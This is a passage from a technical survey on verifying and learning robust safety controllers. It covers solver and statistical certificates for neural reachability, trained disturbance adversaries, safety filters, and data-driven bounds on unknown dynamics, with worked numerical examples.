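When the solver finds a counterexample, Solanki and colleagues retrain the network with a tenth of the samples drawn from the region around the counterexample, then run the solver again. Their training loss also includes the largest error in each batch, because the average error can be low while errors at some points remain large. They tested the method on a point mass with a position, a velocity and a force, over one time unit, using a network with one hidden layer of 16 units.

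| Total error to prove | Training time | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 837 s | 1,367 s | Proved |
| 0.27 | None | 22 s | Counterexample |
| 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | Proved |
| 0.243 | None | 5,537 s | Proved |
| 0.219 | None | 237 s | Counterexample |

Further training could not reach 0.219, so 0.243 was the best bound. This is coarse because the function that defines the initial set is only −0.5 at its lowest point. The solver needed almost three hours in total, even though the problem had only two state variables and no disturbance. The theorem allows an adversary, and the accompanying software includes a pursuit example, but Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that dReal limits the size of the network. DeepReach commonly uses much larger networks, with three hidden layers of 512 units.

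A proof over a region also doesn't cover trajectories that leave it. In the game with α = 1 and β = 0.6, the state can move up to 3.2 in two time units. The solver therefore has to check the residual out to 4.2 from zero to cover every initial state within 1 of zero, whatever the controller does.

### What a statistical certificate covers

Larger networks need a test that takes less computation. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, test the learned controller and ignore the residual. They sample starting states that the network classifies as safe, meaning that their predicted clearance is above a threshold, and simulate a flight from each. If any flights fail, they raise the threshold to the highest predicted clearance among the failed starting states. They then sample again from the smaller safe set, and repeat until all N flights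 in a batch succeed.

If a set is chosen before the samples are drawn and more than a fraction ε of it is unsafe under the controller, N independent flights all succeed with probability below (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 0.001, this probability is below 10⁻¹⁶ for about 37,000 flights. Lin and Bansal's formula, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), requires 75,683 flights for β = 10⁻¹⁶, roughly twice as many.

The test case was a car that moves at 0.6 metres per second and has to avoid a circle of radius 0.25 metres. The network was deliberately trained for only 8,000 rounds instead of the usual 100,000. The procedure finished in four iterations and accepted only states with a predicted clearance above 0.37 metres. A designer can thus still use a badly trained network, but must give up a wide band of usable states.

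This procedure is sensitive to rare errors, since one failed flight with a high predicted clearance can eliminate most of the set. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow k failures among N flights. They choose ε so that

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to k.

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N, so the sum is the probability of at most k failures if a fraction ε of the set is unsafe. In a problem with three cars avoiding each other and nine state variables, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, so with 90 per cent confidence at least 99.979 per cent of the set is safe. Lowering the required safety from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent raised the certified share of the state space from 0.56 to 0.81.

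The formula comes from scenario optimisation, which replaces a requirement on infinitely many cases with the same requirement on a random sample. Conformal prediction, which calibrates a model's error bounds on examples held out from training, leads to the same formula. Lin and Bansal prove that the version of conformal prediction they use is a special case of scenario optimisation, so a designer gains no extra protection by running both.

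Only the starting state is random in these tests. Once it is drawn, the dynamics x' = f(x, u) and the controller determine the flight. ε is a share of the accepted set, weighted by the sampling distribution, and β is the probability of drawing a sample that makes the bound false. Because an unsafe start fails every time, ε is not the chance that a given drone crashes. For example, a drone whose route passes through the unsafe 0.02 per cent every morning will fail every morning.

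A small share of a high-dimensional set's volume can also be a wide region. In a box with 13 dimensions, a smaller box with 70 per cent of the width in every direction has just under 1 per cent of the volume. A certificate with ε = 0.01 could hold even if every state in the smaller box were unsafe.

The certificate also covers only the simulated length of the flight. Wang and colleagues certified several learned values for a model race car using two-second simulations from a million starts, with ε = 0.01. The best set covered about half of the drivable states. On a simpler car with five state variables, they could compare the learned sets with a grid solution. The calibrated network wrongly classified 0.00 per cent of the tested states as safe, which suggests that the method works well where it can be checked. Even so, 0.4 per cent of the test races that used this network as a safety filter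 ended in a collision.

Neither of Lin and Bansal's papers simulates a disturbance, and the second leaves worst-case disturbances to future work. Adding random gusts to the simulations would extend the probabilistic guarantee to those gusts. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) also treats disturbances as random, and learns the states from which a task succeeds with a chosen probability. Its sets were less conservative and more accurate than worst-case sets when the disturbances were random. But a worst-case claim would require simulating each flight under the worst disturbance, and finding that disturbance is the hard part of the original problem.

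### Training an adversary

Reinforcement learning can search for that disturbance. *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (Lutter, Belousov and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the HJI equation to compute the adversary's move directly. Its method, robust fitted value iteration, repeatedly trains a value network to match the result of playing the game for one more interval. The method relies on closed-form solutions, which affine dynamics allow. For example, if the disturbance adds to the velocity and has length at most β, the most harmful disturbance points in the direction in which the value rises fastest.

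They consider four adversaries, which alter the state's velocity, the control, the observed state or the model's parameters. A single adversary strong enough to stand for all four would make the controller too cautious. On a physical pendulum with altered masses, the robust controller performed better than both the version without an adversary and a deep reinforcement-learning method. However, these adversaries follow the network's gradient, as MADR's does, so they are also weak where the gradient is wrong.

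*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) trains three networks together on simulated games. One picks the control, one picks the adversary's disturbance, and the third, the critic, estimates the discounted safety value. The method needs only a simulator, so the dynamics do not have to be affine.

Such training can cycle. In the one-shot game with cost (u − d)² and both inputs between −1 and 1, suppose each player keeps learning the best reply to the other's latest move. The controller learns u = 1 against d = 1, the adversary switches to d = −1, the controller switches to u = −1, and so on. Each new controller has a cost of 0 against the opponent it trained on and 4 against the next one. If it had to face both past opponents, it would choose u = 0 and cut its worst cost to 1, the best security level.

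ISAACS keeps a leaderboard of past opponents for this reason. According to *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), ISAACS also updates the disturbance and the critic more often than the controller, so that the controller faces a nearly up-to-date opponent. *MAGICS* (2024) changes the training rule to account for how the networks respond to each other, and proves local convergence to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits first and the other replies. Near such a point, small changes to the adversary's network gain nothing, but because the result is only local, a quite different disturbance might still do more harm.

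Later results for ISAACS are poor on hard problems. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* reports a test of ISAACS on a 13-state quadrotor that has to fly through a gate. The ISAACS critic classified 68 per cent of states as safe, yet none of the test flights succeeded, and a statistical test could not certify any part of the set. The task is hard because gravity makes failure unavoidable from most random starts, and even the best method succeeded from under 5 per cent of them. The comparison also comes from a paper that presents a rival method. But being wrong about two-thirds of the state space is a large error, and the critic's training loss would not have revealed it.

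### An attack gives a lower bound

A controller's security level is its worst-case loss over all admissible disturbances. A trained adversary produces only one of those disturbances, so the resulting loss is a lower bound on the security level, but a safety guarantee needs an upper bound.

For example, take x' = −2x + d with d between −1 and 1, starting from zero, and let the cost be the largest offset from zero. The security level is 0.5. Suppose training produces an adversary that pushes at full strength but reverses direction every time unit, so the largest offset it causes is 0.43. If there is a wall at 0.45, the controller passes every test against this adversary, but a steady push at full strength still drives the state into the wall. Repeating the test would not reveal the failure, because the adversary would apply the same disturbance each time.

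By contrast, if an attack finds an admissible disturbance that drives the state to 0.43, it proves that this controller cannot guarantee 0.4. Another controller might, so the attack does not give a lower bound on the best security level. Such a bound requires the adversary to have an effective response to every controller, as in the lower half of the residual bound.

The two kinds of bound are most useful together. If a residual check proves that the cost is at most 0.5 and an attack reaches 0.49, the designer knows the security level to within 0.01 and can stop refining the bounds. If the attack reaches only 0.2, either the proven bound is loose or the attack is weak, and improving one or the other could show which.

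A designer can also strengthen the attack with little extra effort by fixing the trained controller and training several new adversaries against it from different starting weights. Each adversary then faces an ordinary optimal control problem, because its opponent no longer changes. If they all stop improving at about the same cost, that is decent evidence that no disturbance is much worse. It is not proof, because they may all miss the same disturbance, such as a well-timed push that the simulator's time step is too coarse to represent.

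### Checking a fallback in flight

The main argument for trained adversaries is that they work on systems too large for proofs about the value function. A designer who also wants a guarantee can check each of the network's plans before relying on it, without proving anything about the network itself. Hsu and colleagues do this with a filter that runs during flight.

Before the drone carries out an action proposed by the task controller, the filter simulates that action followed by the learned safety controller to get a reference path, as Hsu and colleagues describe in a poster. The filter then computes a tube around the path that contains every state the disturbance could cause while a simple tracking controller steers back towards the path. If the tube touches no obstacle, the drone may take the action; otherwise it keeps to the fallback.

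Suppose x' = u + d with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.6, and x must stay below 1. Let the reference path x̄ use a thrust ū between −0.4 and 0.4, and let the drone apply u = ū − 3(x − x̄). The gap e = x − x̄ starts at zero and obeys e' = −3e + d, so |e| never exceeds 0.2 and the total thrust stays within its limit. If the reference path peaks at 0.75, the drone stays below 0.95 and the filter allows the action. If it peaks at 0.85, the bound on x rises to 1.05 and the filter rejects the action. This is overcautious, because a controller that could use full thrust would be able to keep x below 1 from any starting point below 1, whatever the disturbance.

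The learned controller affects how often the filter accepts a plan, but a network error cannot make an unsafe tube pass the filter. The filter checks one path at a time, so it doesn't need a grid over all states. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that learned controllers carry no guarantee on their own, and that the combined controller guarantees safety for a fixed number of steps, H. To extend the guarantee beyond H steps, a plan would have to end somewhere the drone can stay, such as on the ground. The tube depends on the dynamics f and the limit of 0.6, and the drone can leave the tube if either is wrong.

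## Unknown dynamics treated as part of the disturbance

Tubes, residual checks and storage functions all rely on the dynamics f. If a designer fits f to data, the guarantees they provide can fail unless the adversary also controls the error in the fitted model.

### How a model error breaks a certificate

For x' = ax + u + d with a = 1 and γ² = 2, the HJI equation gave the feedback u = −4.449x, with a guaranteed gain of 1.414 and an actual gain of 1.32. If a = 1 was only an estimate, the actual gain could be higher. Under u = −px, it is √(1 + p²)/(p − a), which rises with the true a. It reaches the guaranteed limit of 1.414 at a = 1.22, and at a = 1.5 it is 1.55. The system is still stable at a = 1.5, so an ordinary test flight might not reveal that the guarantee has failed.

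The original inequality still holds if we count the error 0.5x as part of the disturbance. But the designer wanted to compare the output with the wind alone, and this error grows with the output.

If the designer knows that a is at most 1.5, they can let the adversary choose a. With V = ½px², a appears in the Hamiltonian only in the term apx², so the adversary always picks 1.5. The equation becomes ½p² − 3p − 1 = 0, which gives p = 6.32. The feedback u = −6.32x has a gain of 1.33 at a = 1.5 and 1.20 at a = 1, and the guarantee of 1.414 holds even if a varies during the flight. This feedback uses 42 per cent more thrust at any given offset than the one designed for a = 1. If a is in fact 1, the average cost under white noise rises from 3.01 to 3.85.

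Controllers designed close to the optimal attenuation level γ\* = 1 tolerate only much smaller errors. The table gives the largest true value of a at which each controller, designed for a = 1, still meets its own guarantee.

| γ in the equation | p in u = −px | Largest a |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.10 | 1.47 |
| 1.414 | 4.45 | 1.22 |
| 1.1 | 12.0 | 1.05 |
| 1.01 | 102 | 1.005 |

Pan and Başar study this question for linear systems with small nonlinear errors in *Robustness of Minimax Controllers to Nonlinear Perturbations* (University of Illinois report, 1994; text dated August 1993). The errors are scaled by a number ε and may alter the dynamics, the measurements and the cost. Under standard conditions on a system with no final time, they prove that γ\* of the true system converges to γ\* of the model as ε goes to zero. They also prove that a controller designed for any γ above γ\* still guarantees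 the same γ when ε is below a computable threshold, because the controller's actual gain on the model is below γ, as 1.32 was below 1.414.

The thresholds can be tiny. In one example, a scalar system with noisy measurements, γ\* is 1.823. A design for γ = 3 provably tolerates ε up to 0.0032, one for γ = 2 up to 0.00003, and one for γ = 1.83 up to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. These are lower bounds, so the controllers may tolerate more. In a second example, the threshold for γ = 2 was 0.117, but the controller still performed well in simulations with ε = 0.2.

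In flights of fixed length with noisy measurements and an unknown starting state, however, the ordinary controller may fail to maintain its attenuation level, no matter how small the errors are. Pan and Başar restore the level by designing the controller as if the starting state were less certain than it is.

For learned models, a more serious restriction is that the error in the dynamics must vanish at the rest point and grow at most in proportion to |x|. A fitted network will rarely satisfy this. If the true system is x' = x + u + d + 0.01, the feedback u = −4.449x lets the state settle at 0.003 with no wind. The output energy then grows without bound while the disturbance energy is zero, so no finite gain exists. An offset of 0.003 does negligible practical harm, which suggests that this kind of error should be described by a bound on the velocity error at each state rather than by a gain.

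### Letting the adversary choose the velocity

Let E(x, u) be the uncertainty set, which contains every velocity that the designer considers possible at state x under control u. The adversary now picks the velocity v directly from this set. If the running cost depends only on x and u, the HJI equation becomes

V̂_t + min over u, max over v in E(x, u) of [L(x, u) + V̂_x · v] = 0, with V̂(T, x) = g(x).

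For example, if a model predicts a velocity of 0.7 with an error of at most 0.2, and the wind changes the velocity by at most 0.1 in either direction, E is the interval from 0.4 to 1.0.

The value V̂ is an upper bound on the true value V whenever E(x, u) contains the true velocity f(x, u, d) for every state, control and admissible disturbance. If V̂ is smooth, the first half of the verification theorem proves this. When the controller uses the u that attains the outer minimum, V̂ falls at least as fast as the running cost accumulates, because the true velocity always lies in E. The total cost of the flight is therefore at most V̂(t, x). The best controller does at least as well, so V ≤ V̂.

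If V̂ has kinks, we can compare the two equations instead. Enlarging the adversary's choices can only raise the min-max, so the Hamiltonian built from E is at least as large as the true one at every state and gradient. V̂ therefore satisfies V̂_t + H ≤ 0 in the viscosity sense, where H is the true Hamiltonian. That makes V̂ a supersolution of the true equation, and the comparison principle gives V ≤ V̂. The same argument works for the safety value, so every state that V̂ classifies as safe really is safe.

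The guarantee is valid as long as the error bound is correct, even if the model is bad, though a bad model makes the guarantee loose. If the bound is even slightly too small, the proof gives no guarantee, however accurate the model is.

The guarantee can be loose even when E is as small as the data allow, because the adversary may choose a different velocity each time the state returns to the same place, while a real model error is often the same each time. On the lightly damped spring, for example, a well-timed force of at most 0.1 could drive the weight to 0.64. If the force is an unknown constant within the same limits, such as the error of a badly calibrated motor, a weight that starts from rest at zero overshoots to at most 0.17.

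### Estimating the error with a Gaussian process

To build E, a designer needs an error bound even at states without measurements. A Gaussian process can provide one. It is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from measured values and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The designer must first specify how the correlation between errors at two states depends on the distance between them.

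Suppose the designer expects errors with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of e^(−r²/2) between states a distance r apart. After one exact measurement, the standard deviation at distance r from the measured state is √(1 − e^(−r²)). It is zero at the measured state, 0.47 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.99 at a distance of 2, where the measurement barely reduces the designer's uncertainty.

Anayo Akametalu and colleagues combined Gaussian processes with reachability in 2014, and Fisac and colleagues developed the idea into their safety framework. They treat the model error as an unknown function of the state and bound it at each state by an interval around the Gaussian process's prediction. The adversary can choose any error within that interval. New measurements usually narrow the bounds, and the safe set can then grow.

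The bounds hold only with some probability. If the assumed correlation is right, an interval of three standard deviations misses the true error at a given state with a probability of 0.3 per cent. That figure is wrong if the true error changes faster than the designer assumed. A flight also passes through many states, and the containment proof requires the interval to contain the true error at all of them.

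Fisac and colleagues therefore also check the bounds during flight. If the measured error lies inside the interval with some margin, it must stay inside for a while, because both the error and the interval change at limited rates as the state moves. With a margin of 0.2, a combined rate of change of 2 per unit of distance and a top speed of 1, the bound stays valid for at least 0.1 time units. The filter takes over when the margin gets small, before the error leaves the interval.

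They tested this on a quadrotor that was learning to fly up and down near the ground, and switched on a fan that the model did not include. With the check, the quadrotor backed away from the affected region. Without it, the same kind of worst-case safety controller let the quadrotor hit the ground. The comparison illustrates the containment condition, because the controller without the check was solving its game correctly for a set that no longer contained the actual disturbance.

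A Gaussian process can also supply the disturbance in an attenuation game. *Learning-Based Nonlinear H∞ Control via Game-Theoretic Differential Dynamic Programming* (Sun and Trafalis, 2021) adds the predicted error to the model and multiplies the disturbance by the standard deviation of that prediction. A disturbance of size 1 then represents an error of one standard deviation, and the game penalizes the adversary by γ² times the square of the disturbance. The error therefore needs no hard limit, but if it persists, the bound on the cost grows with time, as it did for a steady wind.

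Sun and Trafalis also assume the Isaacs condition. It can fail in their model, because the standard deviation that multiplies the disturbance may depend on the control.

### Errors that depend on the control

The framework of Fisac and colleagues assumes that the error does not depend on the control, although they say the theory can be adapted. This assumption can hide an error. Suppose the true system is x' = 1.5x + 1.112u and the model is x' = x + u. If all the data come from flights with u = −4.449x, both equations give x' = −3.449x (to within rounding), and the measured error is practically zero at every state. With the thrust off (u = 0), the model predicts a velocity of x, but the true velocity is 1.5x. A new controller computed from the model would use controls not covered by the data.

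In *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024) include this dependence. They train five neural networks of the form f₁(x) + f₂(x)u and use their average as the model. The adversary may alter each entry of f₁ and f₂ by up to three standard deviations across the networks. Although the adversary's change to f₂ multiplies u, the min-max still has a closed form when every quantity has separate limits.

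In a scalar example, suppose |u| ≤ 1 and V_x = 1, so the controller lowers V by moving the state left. If the thrust's effectiveness lies between 0.5 and 1.5, full thrust to the left is best and guarantees a contribution of at most −0.5 to the velocity. If the effectiveness lies between −0.2 and 0.8, the same thrust might push the state to the right, so the best worst-case choice is no thrust.

A simpler method replaces the uncertain product with an error fixed at its full-thrust size. In the first case, where the effectiveness is 1 ± 0.5, this method would assume an error of up to 0.5 even at zero thrust. Wang and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 108 degrees of upright for 0.7 seconds, using 300 training samples. Their method's safe set lay entirely inside the true one and was larger than the simpler method's set. The average model without an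 error bound produced a set that included unsafe states. In a test on a small wheeled robot carrying a load, the average model's safety controller let the robot leave its permitted area from both starting points tried, while the robust controller kept it inside from two nearby ones.

The factor of three is a heuristic. Five networks trained on the same data can agree closely and all be wrong, especially far from the data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may not match the real errors. The pendulum result shows that the bounds were adequate for a system whose true dynamics were known, but it does not establish the containment condition for other systems.

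### The Data-Driven Hamiltonian

A designer can also bound the velocity directly from measurements, without a model. In *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025) start from records (xᵢ, uᵢ, vᵢ) of a state, the control applied there and the resulting velocity. They assume a known Lipschitz constant C for the dynamics. At a new state x, the velocity under uᵢ must then lie in the ball of radius C|x − xᵢ| around vᵢ.

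The largest value of λ · v over this ball is λ · vᵢ + C|λ||x − xᵢ|. Each record therefore gives an upper bound on the Hamiltonian, and the Data-Driven Hamiltonian is the best of these bounds:

Ĥ(x, λ) = min over i of [L(x, uᵢ) + λ · vᵢ + C|λ||x − xᵢ|].

Choi and colleagues derived it for safety problems, which have no running cost L. Their proof uses a game in which the controller picks a record and the adversary picks a point in that record's ball. This game's value is at least as high as the true value because the controller can use only recorded controls and the true velocity is just one of the adversary's options.

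For example, suppose the true system is x' = x + u, which the designer does not know, C = 1, and the only record is x = 0, u = −1, v = −1. At x = 0.4, the velocity under u = −1 must lie between −1.4 and −0.6, so the state moves towards zero at a speed of at least 0.6. Repeating the argument at each point along the way shows that the state reaches zero within 0.51 time units. This bound is exact because the worst velocity in the ball is the true one. To the left of zero, the record does not help, because it covers only u = −1, which pushes the state further left. A second record with u = 1 would fix this.

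*Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Neural Optimal Control* (Strong, Surya and colleagues, October 2026) adds the running cost and allows controls that no record contains. If the velocity changes by at most C_u per unit of control, the ball for a new control u has radius C|x − xᵢ| + C_u|u − uᵢ|. Its first test was on a linear system with two state variables, two controls and a quadratic cost, whose best controller is known. The table gives the number of records each method needed to come within 2 per cent of the lowest cost. CQL, IQL and FQL are reinforcement-learning methods that, like the Data-Driven Hamiltonian, learn from a fixed set of data.

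| Source of the records | Data-Driven Hamiltonian | CQL and IQL | FQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights under the best controller | About 5,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| The same with random noise | About 5,000 | 5,000 | Over 20,000 |
| Flights under random controls | 1,000 | Over 20,000 | Over 20,000 |
| Random states and controls | 75 | Over 20,000 | Over 20,000 |

The three learning methods stay close to the recorded actions, which works well when those actions are good. The Data-Driven Hamiltonian uses the records only to learn how the system responds, so it benefits more from varied controls than from good ones. Part of its advantage in these runs comes from being given a separate sensitivity bound for every entry of the system's two matrices, which amounts to knowing the size of each entry but not its sign. With only the two constants C and C_u, it still had the lowest cost on 20,000 records from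 random flights, 2 per cent above the optimum, compared with 13 to 61 per cent for the other methods.

The second test was a simulated lunar lander with six state variables and three thrusters. A grid was infeasible, so Strong and colleagues trained a neural solver on the residual with Ĥ in place of the true Hamiltonian. They added simulated flights in which the adversary chose the worst velocity in each uncertainty set. From 30,000 records, the resulting controller had an average cost of 1.62, compared with 2.37 without the simulated flights and 1.50 for a planner that knew the true dynamics. Its gap to the planner was 67 per cent smaller than FQL's and 72 per cent smaller than CQL's. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that learns by trial and error, needed about 1.1 million samples to match this result, roughly 37 times as many.

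The factor of 37 overstates the method's own benefit. SAC had no sensitivity bounds, while the Data-Driven Hamiltonian used a matrix of them derived from the lander's true equations. Its records also came from states sampled at random over the whole region, which is possible in a simulator but not with a real lander. An ordinary neural model fitted to the same 30,000 records and combined with online planning is a more informative comparison, and it reached 1.52 to 1.54. That method must repeatedly solve an optimisation problem during the flight and has no error bound, but a designer who cares only about average cost would prefer it. The lander test measured average cost and did not check the worst-case guarantee, which would also require a bound on the neural solver's residual.

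### Testing the assumptions

The guarantee depends on C being large enough. In the one-record example, C = 0.5 puts the velocity at x = 0.4 between −1.2 and −0.8, which excludes the true value of −0.6. The designer would conclude that the state reaches zero within 0.45 time units, when it actually takes 0.51. Estimating C from the records risks making it too small, because the steepest slope between two exact records never exceeds the true constant and usually falls short of it. A designer who estimates C this way should add a generous margin.

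Too large a C keeps the guarantee valid but weakens it. With C = 2, the guaranteed arrival time rises to 0.80. With C = 3, the velocity at x = 0.4 could be as high as 0.2, so the record no longer guarantees any progress. Strong and colleagues found that, in the linear problem with 500 records, doubling their sensitivity bounds raised the cost by 4 to 34 per cent and quadrupling them raised it by 10 to 61 per cent, depending on the data. They did not test bounds that were too small.

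Both papers also assume exact velocities. In practice a designer computes a velocity from two measured positions, and errors of 0.001 in positions taken 0.01 seconds apart can produce an error of 0.2. A longer interval reduces this error but averages out changes in velocity. If the acceleration is at most 1, the best interval is about 0.06 seconds and the remaining error is at most 0.06. Adding this amount to every radius preserves the guarantee.

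Wind needs a larger correction. If gusts change the velocity by up to 0.6, a record may include a gust of 0.6 in one direction and the next flight may have one of 0.6 in the other, so each radius must grow by 1.2. Suppose the designer recorded v = −1 at x = 0 under u = −1 in still air. From this record, the designer can conclude only that the velocity in a later gust is at most 0.2, although the true maximum is −0.4. Repeating the measurement helps, because Ĥ uses the record with the lowest bound. A record taken during the strongest gust to the left has v = −1.6 and gives the true maximum of −0.4. According to Strong and colleagues, Mohammad Bajelani and others extended the method to measurement noise and disturbances in 2026.

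The guarantee holds despite gaps in the data because the balls grow with distance from the nearest record. But the gaps can make it useless, especially with many state variables. Ten records along each of six axes require a million records for each control tried. Knowing part of the physics reduces the need for data. For example, the rate of change of position is velocity, so a designer can leave that component out of the uncertainty set. On the lander, this reduced the cost from 1.71 to 1.62.

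Liu and colleagues use more of this structure by treating the parameters of the dynamics as uncertain. The data narrow the range of parameters, and the bound includes a term for the remaining uncertainty. When they left this term out in a two-state example, the method could label unsafe states as safe.

### When no action is safe

An uncertainty set can be so large that no control is guaranteed to keep the system safe. Let x' = x + u + e, where u is the control, with |u| ≤ 1, and e is the model error, with |e| ≤ c. To hold the state within a distance X of zero, the control must overcome the drift and the error at the edge, so X + c can be at most 1. With c = 0.2, the controller can keep the state within 0.8 of zero. When c exceeds 1, there is no safe set.

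This happened in the pendulum experiment of Wang and colleagues, where one comparison used conformal prediction to set an error bound that covers 95 per cent of cases. The bound was the same at every state, so the states with the largest errors determined it everywhere, and the computed safe set was empty even though the pendulum had many safe states. A non-empty set would still not have been a worst-case guarantee, because errors could exceed the bound in 5 per cent of cases.

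A designer can collect data where the system is already known to be safe. Shrinking the disturbance set just until a safe action appears would defeat the set's purpose. Choi and colleagues start with a small region in which a simple backup controller works, and fly short experiments near its edge. Each batch of data tightens the disturbance bounds there, which enlarges the computed safe set and allows the next batch to go further. A safety filter based on the current safe set monitors every flight.

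They tested this on a simulation of the XV-15, a tiltrotor aircraft. After 20 rounds of one-second flights, the computed set covered 51.6 per cent of the true safe set's volume. It never included an unsafe state, and no experiment broke the safety limits. The final calculation needed only 4,294 of the 43,000 records. Treating nearly half of the safe states as unsafe is a considerable loss, but flight testers also start from a small envelope and extend it step by step. The method still needs the initial region and backup controller, which data alone cannot supply safely.

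## Learning the controller from measured data without a model

With an uncertainty set, a designer bounds f and then solves the HJI equation against that bound. Adaptive dynamic programming leaves f out and fits the value function to measured trajectories. The designer writes V as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions,

V(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_Nφ_N(x),

and looks for weights that agree with the costs recorded in flight. For a drone with position p and velocity v, the basis might be p², pv and v². Papers in this field call the fitted V the critic and the control rule computed from it the actor.

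### How the dynamics drop out

Take the attenuation game for x' = f(x) + g(x)u + k(x)d, where the designer knows g and k but not f. As in policy iteration, we fix a control rule μ(x) and a disturbance rule ν(x), find their value, and then improve both rules. The value of the fixed rules satisfies

V_x(f + gμ + kν) + r = 0, with r = ½|y|² + ½|μ|² − ½γ²|ν|².

The recorded flight may have used a different thrust u and met a different wind d. By the chain rule, V changed along it at the rate

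V_x(f + gμ + kν) + V_x[g(u − μ) + k(d − ν)].

The first term equals −r, so integrating over a window of length τ gives

V(x(t + τ)) − V(x(t)) = −∫ r ds + ∫ V_x[g(u − μ) + k(d − ν)] ds.

The function f no longer appears, because the two measured states already contain its effect. The equation is linear in the weights, so each window of data gives one linear equation, and least squares can combine the equations from many windows. The improved rules are μ = −gᵀV_xᵀ and ν = kᵀV_xᵀ/γ².

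If g and k are also unknown, the designer can fit the products V_x g and V_x k as extra unknown functions. This requires more data but no separate model.

### One fitting step by hand

Let the true system be x' = ax + u + d with a = 1, y = x and γ² = 2. The designer does not know a. The drone flies with u = −5x in a steady, measured wind of d = 0.5, and x falls from 1 to 0.7115 in 0.1 time units. From the recorded values of x, the designer computes ∫x² ds = 0.0723 and ∫x ds = 0.0846.

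To evaluate the rules μ = −5x and ν = 0, set V = ½px². The running cost is 13x², and the identity becomes

½p(0.7115² − 1) = −13 × 0.0723 + 0.5p × 0.0846.

This gives p = 3.25, the same value that policy iteration gave when a was known. The improved rules are μ = −3.25x and ν = 1.625x. The designer can evaluate them on the same record, without another flight, to get p = 5.03. Later rounds also match the earlier calculation.

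Reusing one record in this way makes the result sensitive to measurement errors. If the final reading is off by 0.01, the first estimate lies between 3.17 and 3.33, but the second can lie between 4.3 and 6.0. The second estimate varies more because the fit has to extrapolate far beyond the data. The recorded state shrank quickly, while the second pair of rules would make it shrink at a rate of only 0.625x.

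### From identifiers to off-policy learning

The 2011 conference paper *Nonlinear Two-Player Zero-Sum Game Approximate Solution Using a Policy Iteration Algorithm*, by Johnson, Bhasin and Dixon, describes the early work. Draguna Vrabie and Frank Lewis showed in 2009 that policy iteration for a single player requires knowing only part of the dynamics. Kyriakos Vamvoudakis and Lewis then developed a method that updates the actor and critic at the same time, and in 2010 they extended it to two-player games with known dynamics.

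Johnson and colleagues removed the need to know f, g or k by adding an identifier, a neural network that predicts the state and corrects itself using its prediction errors. They prove that the predicted state converges to the measured one and that the state ends up in a bounded region, but they report no simulation. The identifier is still a model, and accurate predictions don't prove that it has learned the right dynamics. For a drone at rest without inputs, any f with f(0) = 0 predicts the motion perfectly.

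Luo, Wu and Huang (2013), in *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning for H∞ Control Design*, learn the controller without the identifier. "Off-policy" means that the data may come from rules other than those under evaluation, as in the second step of the scalar example. Otherwise, a real drone would have to fly under each intermediate controller and in worst-case wind produced on demand, which is impractical. They prove that their method converges, and test it on a linear model of an F-16 aircraft and on a rotational/translational actuator.

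### Inputs that excite every direction

One informative window is enough to determine a single weight, but determining several requires windows that differ. Suppose every recorded flight has v = −p and uses the rules under evaluation. Then p², pv and v² always change in the same proportions, so the data determine only w₁ − w₂ + w₃. The weights (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) therefore fit the data equally well. For a drone whose thrust acts on v, the first gives u = −p − 2v and the second gives u = −p − 4v.

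The traditional remedy is persistent excitation, which means adding a probing signal that keeps moving the state in every direction for as long as learning continues. This conflicts with bringing the drone to rest, which a good controller should do. Newer methods therefore store informative windows of measured data and keep reusing them.

Vu and Doan (2026), in *Predefined-Time Resilient Integral Reinforcement Learning for Input-Constrained Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, learn a controller for a simulated two-joint robot arm from measured data, without a model. They fit 20 weights to 200 stored samples. Their measure of how well the data cover the least-explored direction passed its threshold after 0.13 seconds, within the 0.3 seconds they set aside for collecting data.

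Vu and Doan point out that shorter windows accumulate less error when the actual inputs differ from the assumed ones, but also contain less information. In the scalar example, if the window were shortened from 0.1 to 0.01, the same reading error of 0.01 could put the first estimate anywhere between 2.6 and 4.3.

Safety constraints can also stop a learning system from collecting the data it needs. *Synthesizing Safety in Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control for Disturbed High-Relative-Degree Systems* (Shangguan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adds a force that repels the system from obstacles and learns the value of the resulting game. In one simulation, a point had to reach the origin from behind a lens-shaped obstacle. With weak repulsion, the pull towards the origin and the push from the obstacle cancelled, so the point stopped and collected no further data about the route around the obstacle.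 A temporary sideways push, which the game counts as a disturbance, freed it. Making the repulsion ten times stronger also worked.

Their learning rule evaluates the residual of the HJI equation directly, which requires f but allows the rule to use sampled states that the system has not visited. They also tested the method with γ = 2 on a two-state nonlinear system near a circular obstacle, and with γ = 4 on a robot crossing a minefield while a current pushed it off course. The robot briefly violated the safety limit until they added a term that enlarges the margin near obstacles.

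The safety argument relies on a repulsion that grows without limit near an obstacle. With a wall at x = 1, a barrier function of 1/(1 − x) and a gain of 0.2, the repelling thrust at a distance of 0.1 is 20. A drone with limited thrust could not deliver it, so this guarantee does not replace a safety value that accounts for the thrust limit.

### Disturbances that nobody measures

The integral identity contains the actual disturbance d. If the designer in the scalar example had ignored the wind of 0.5, the first estimate would have been 3.81 instead of 3.25. Ignoring an equal wind in the opposite direction would have given 2.82.

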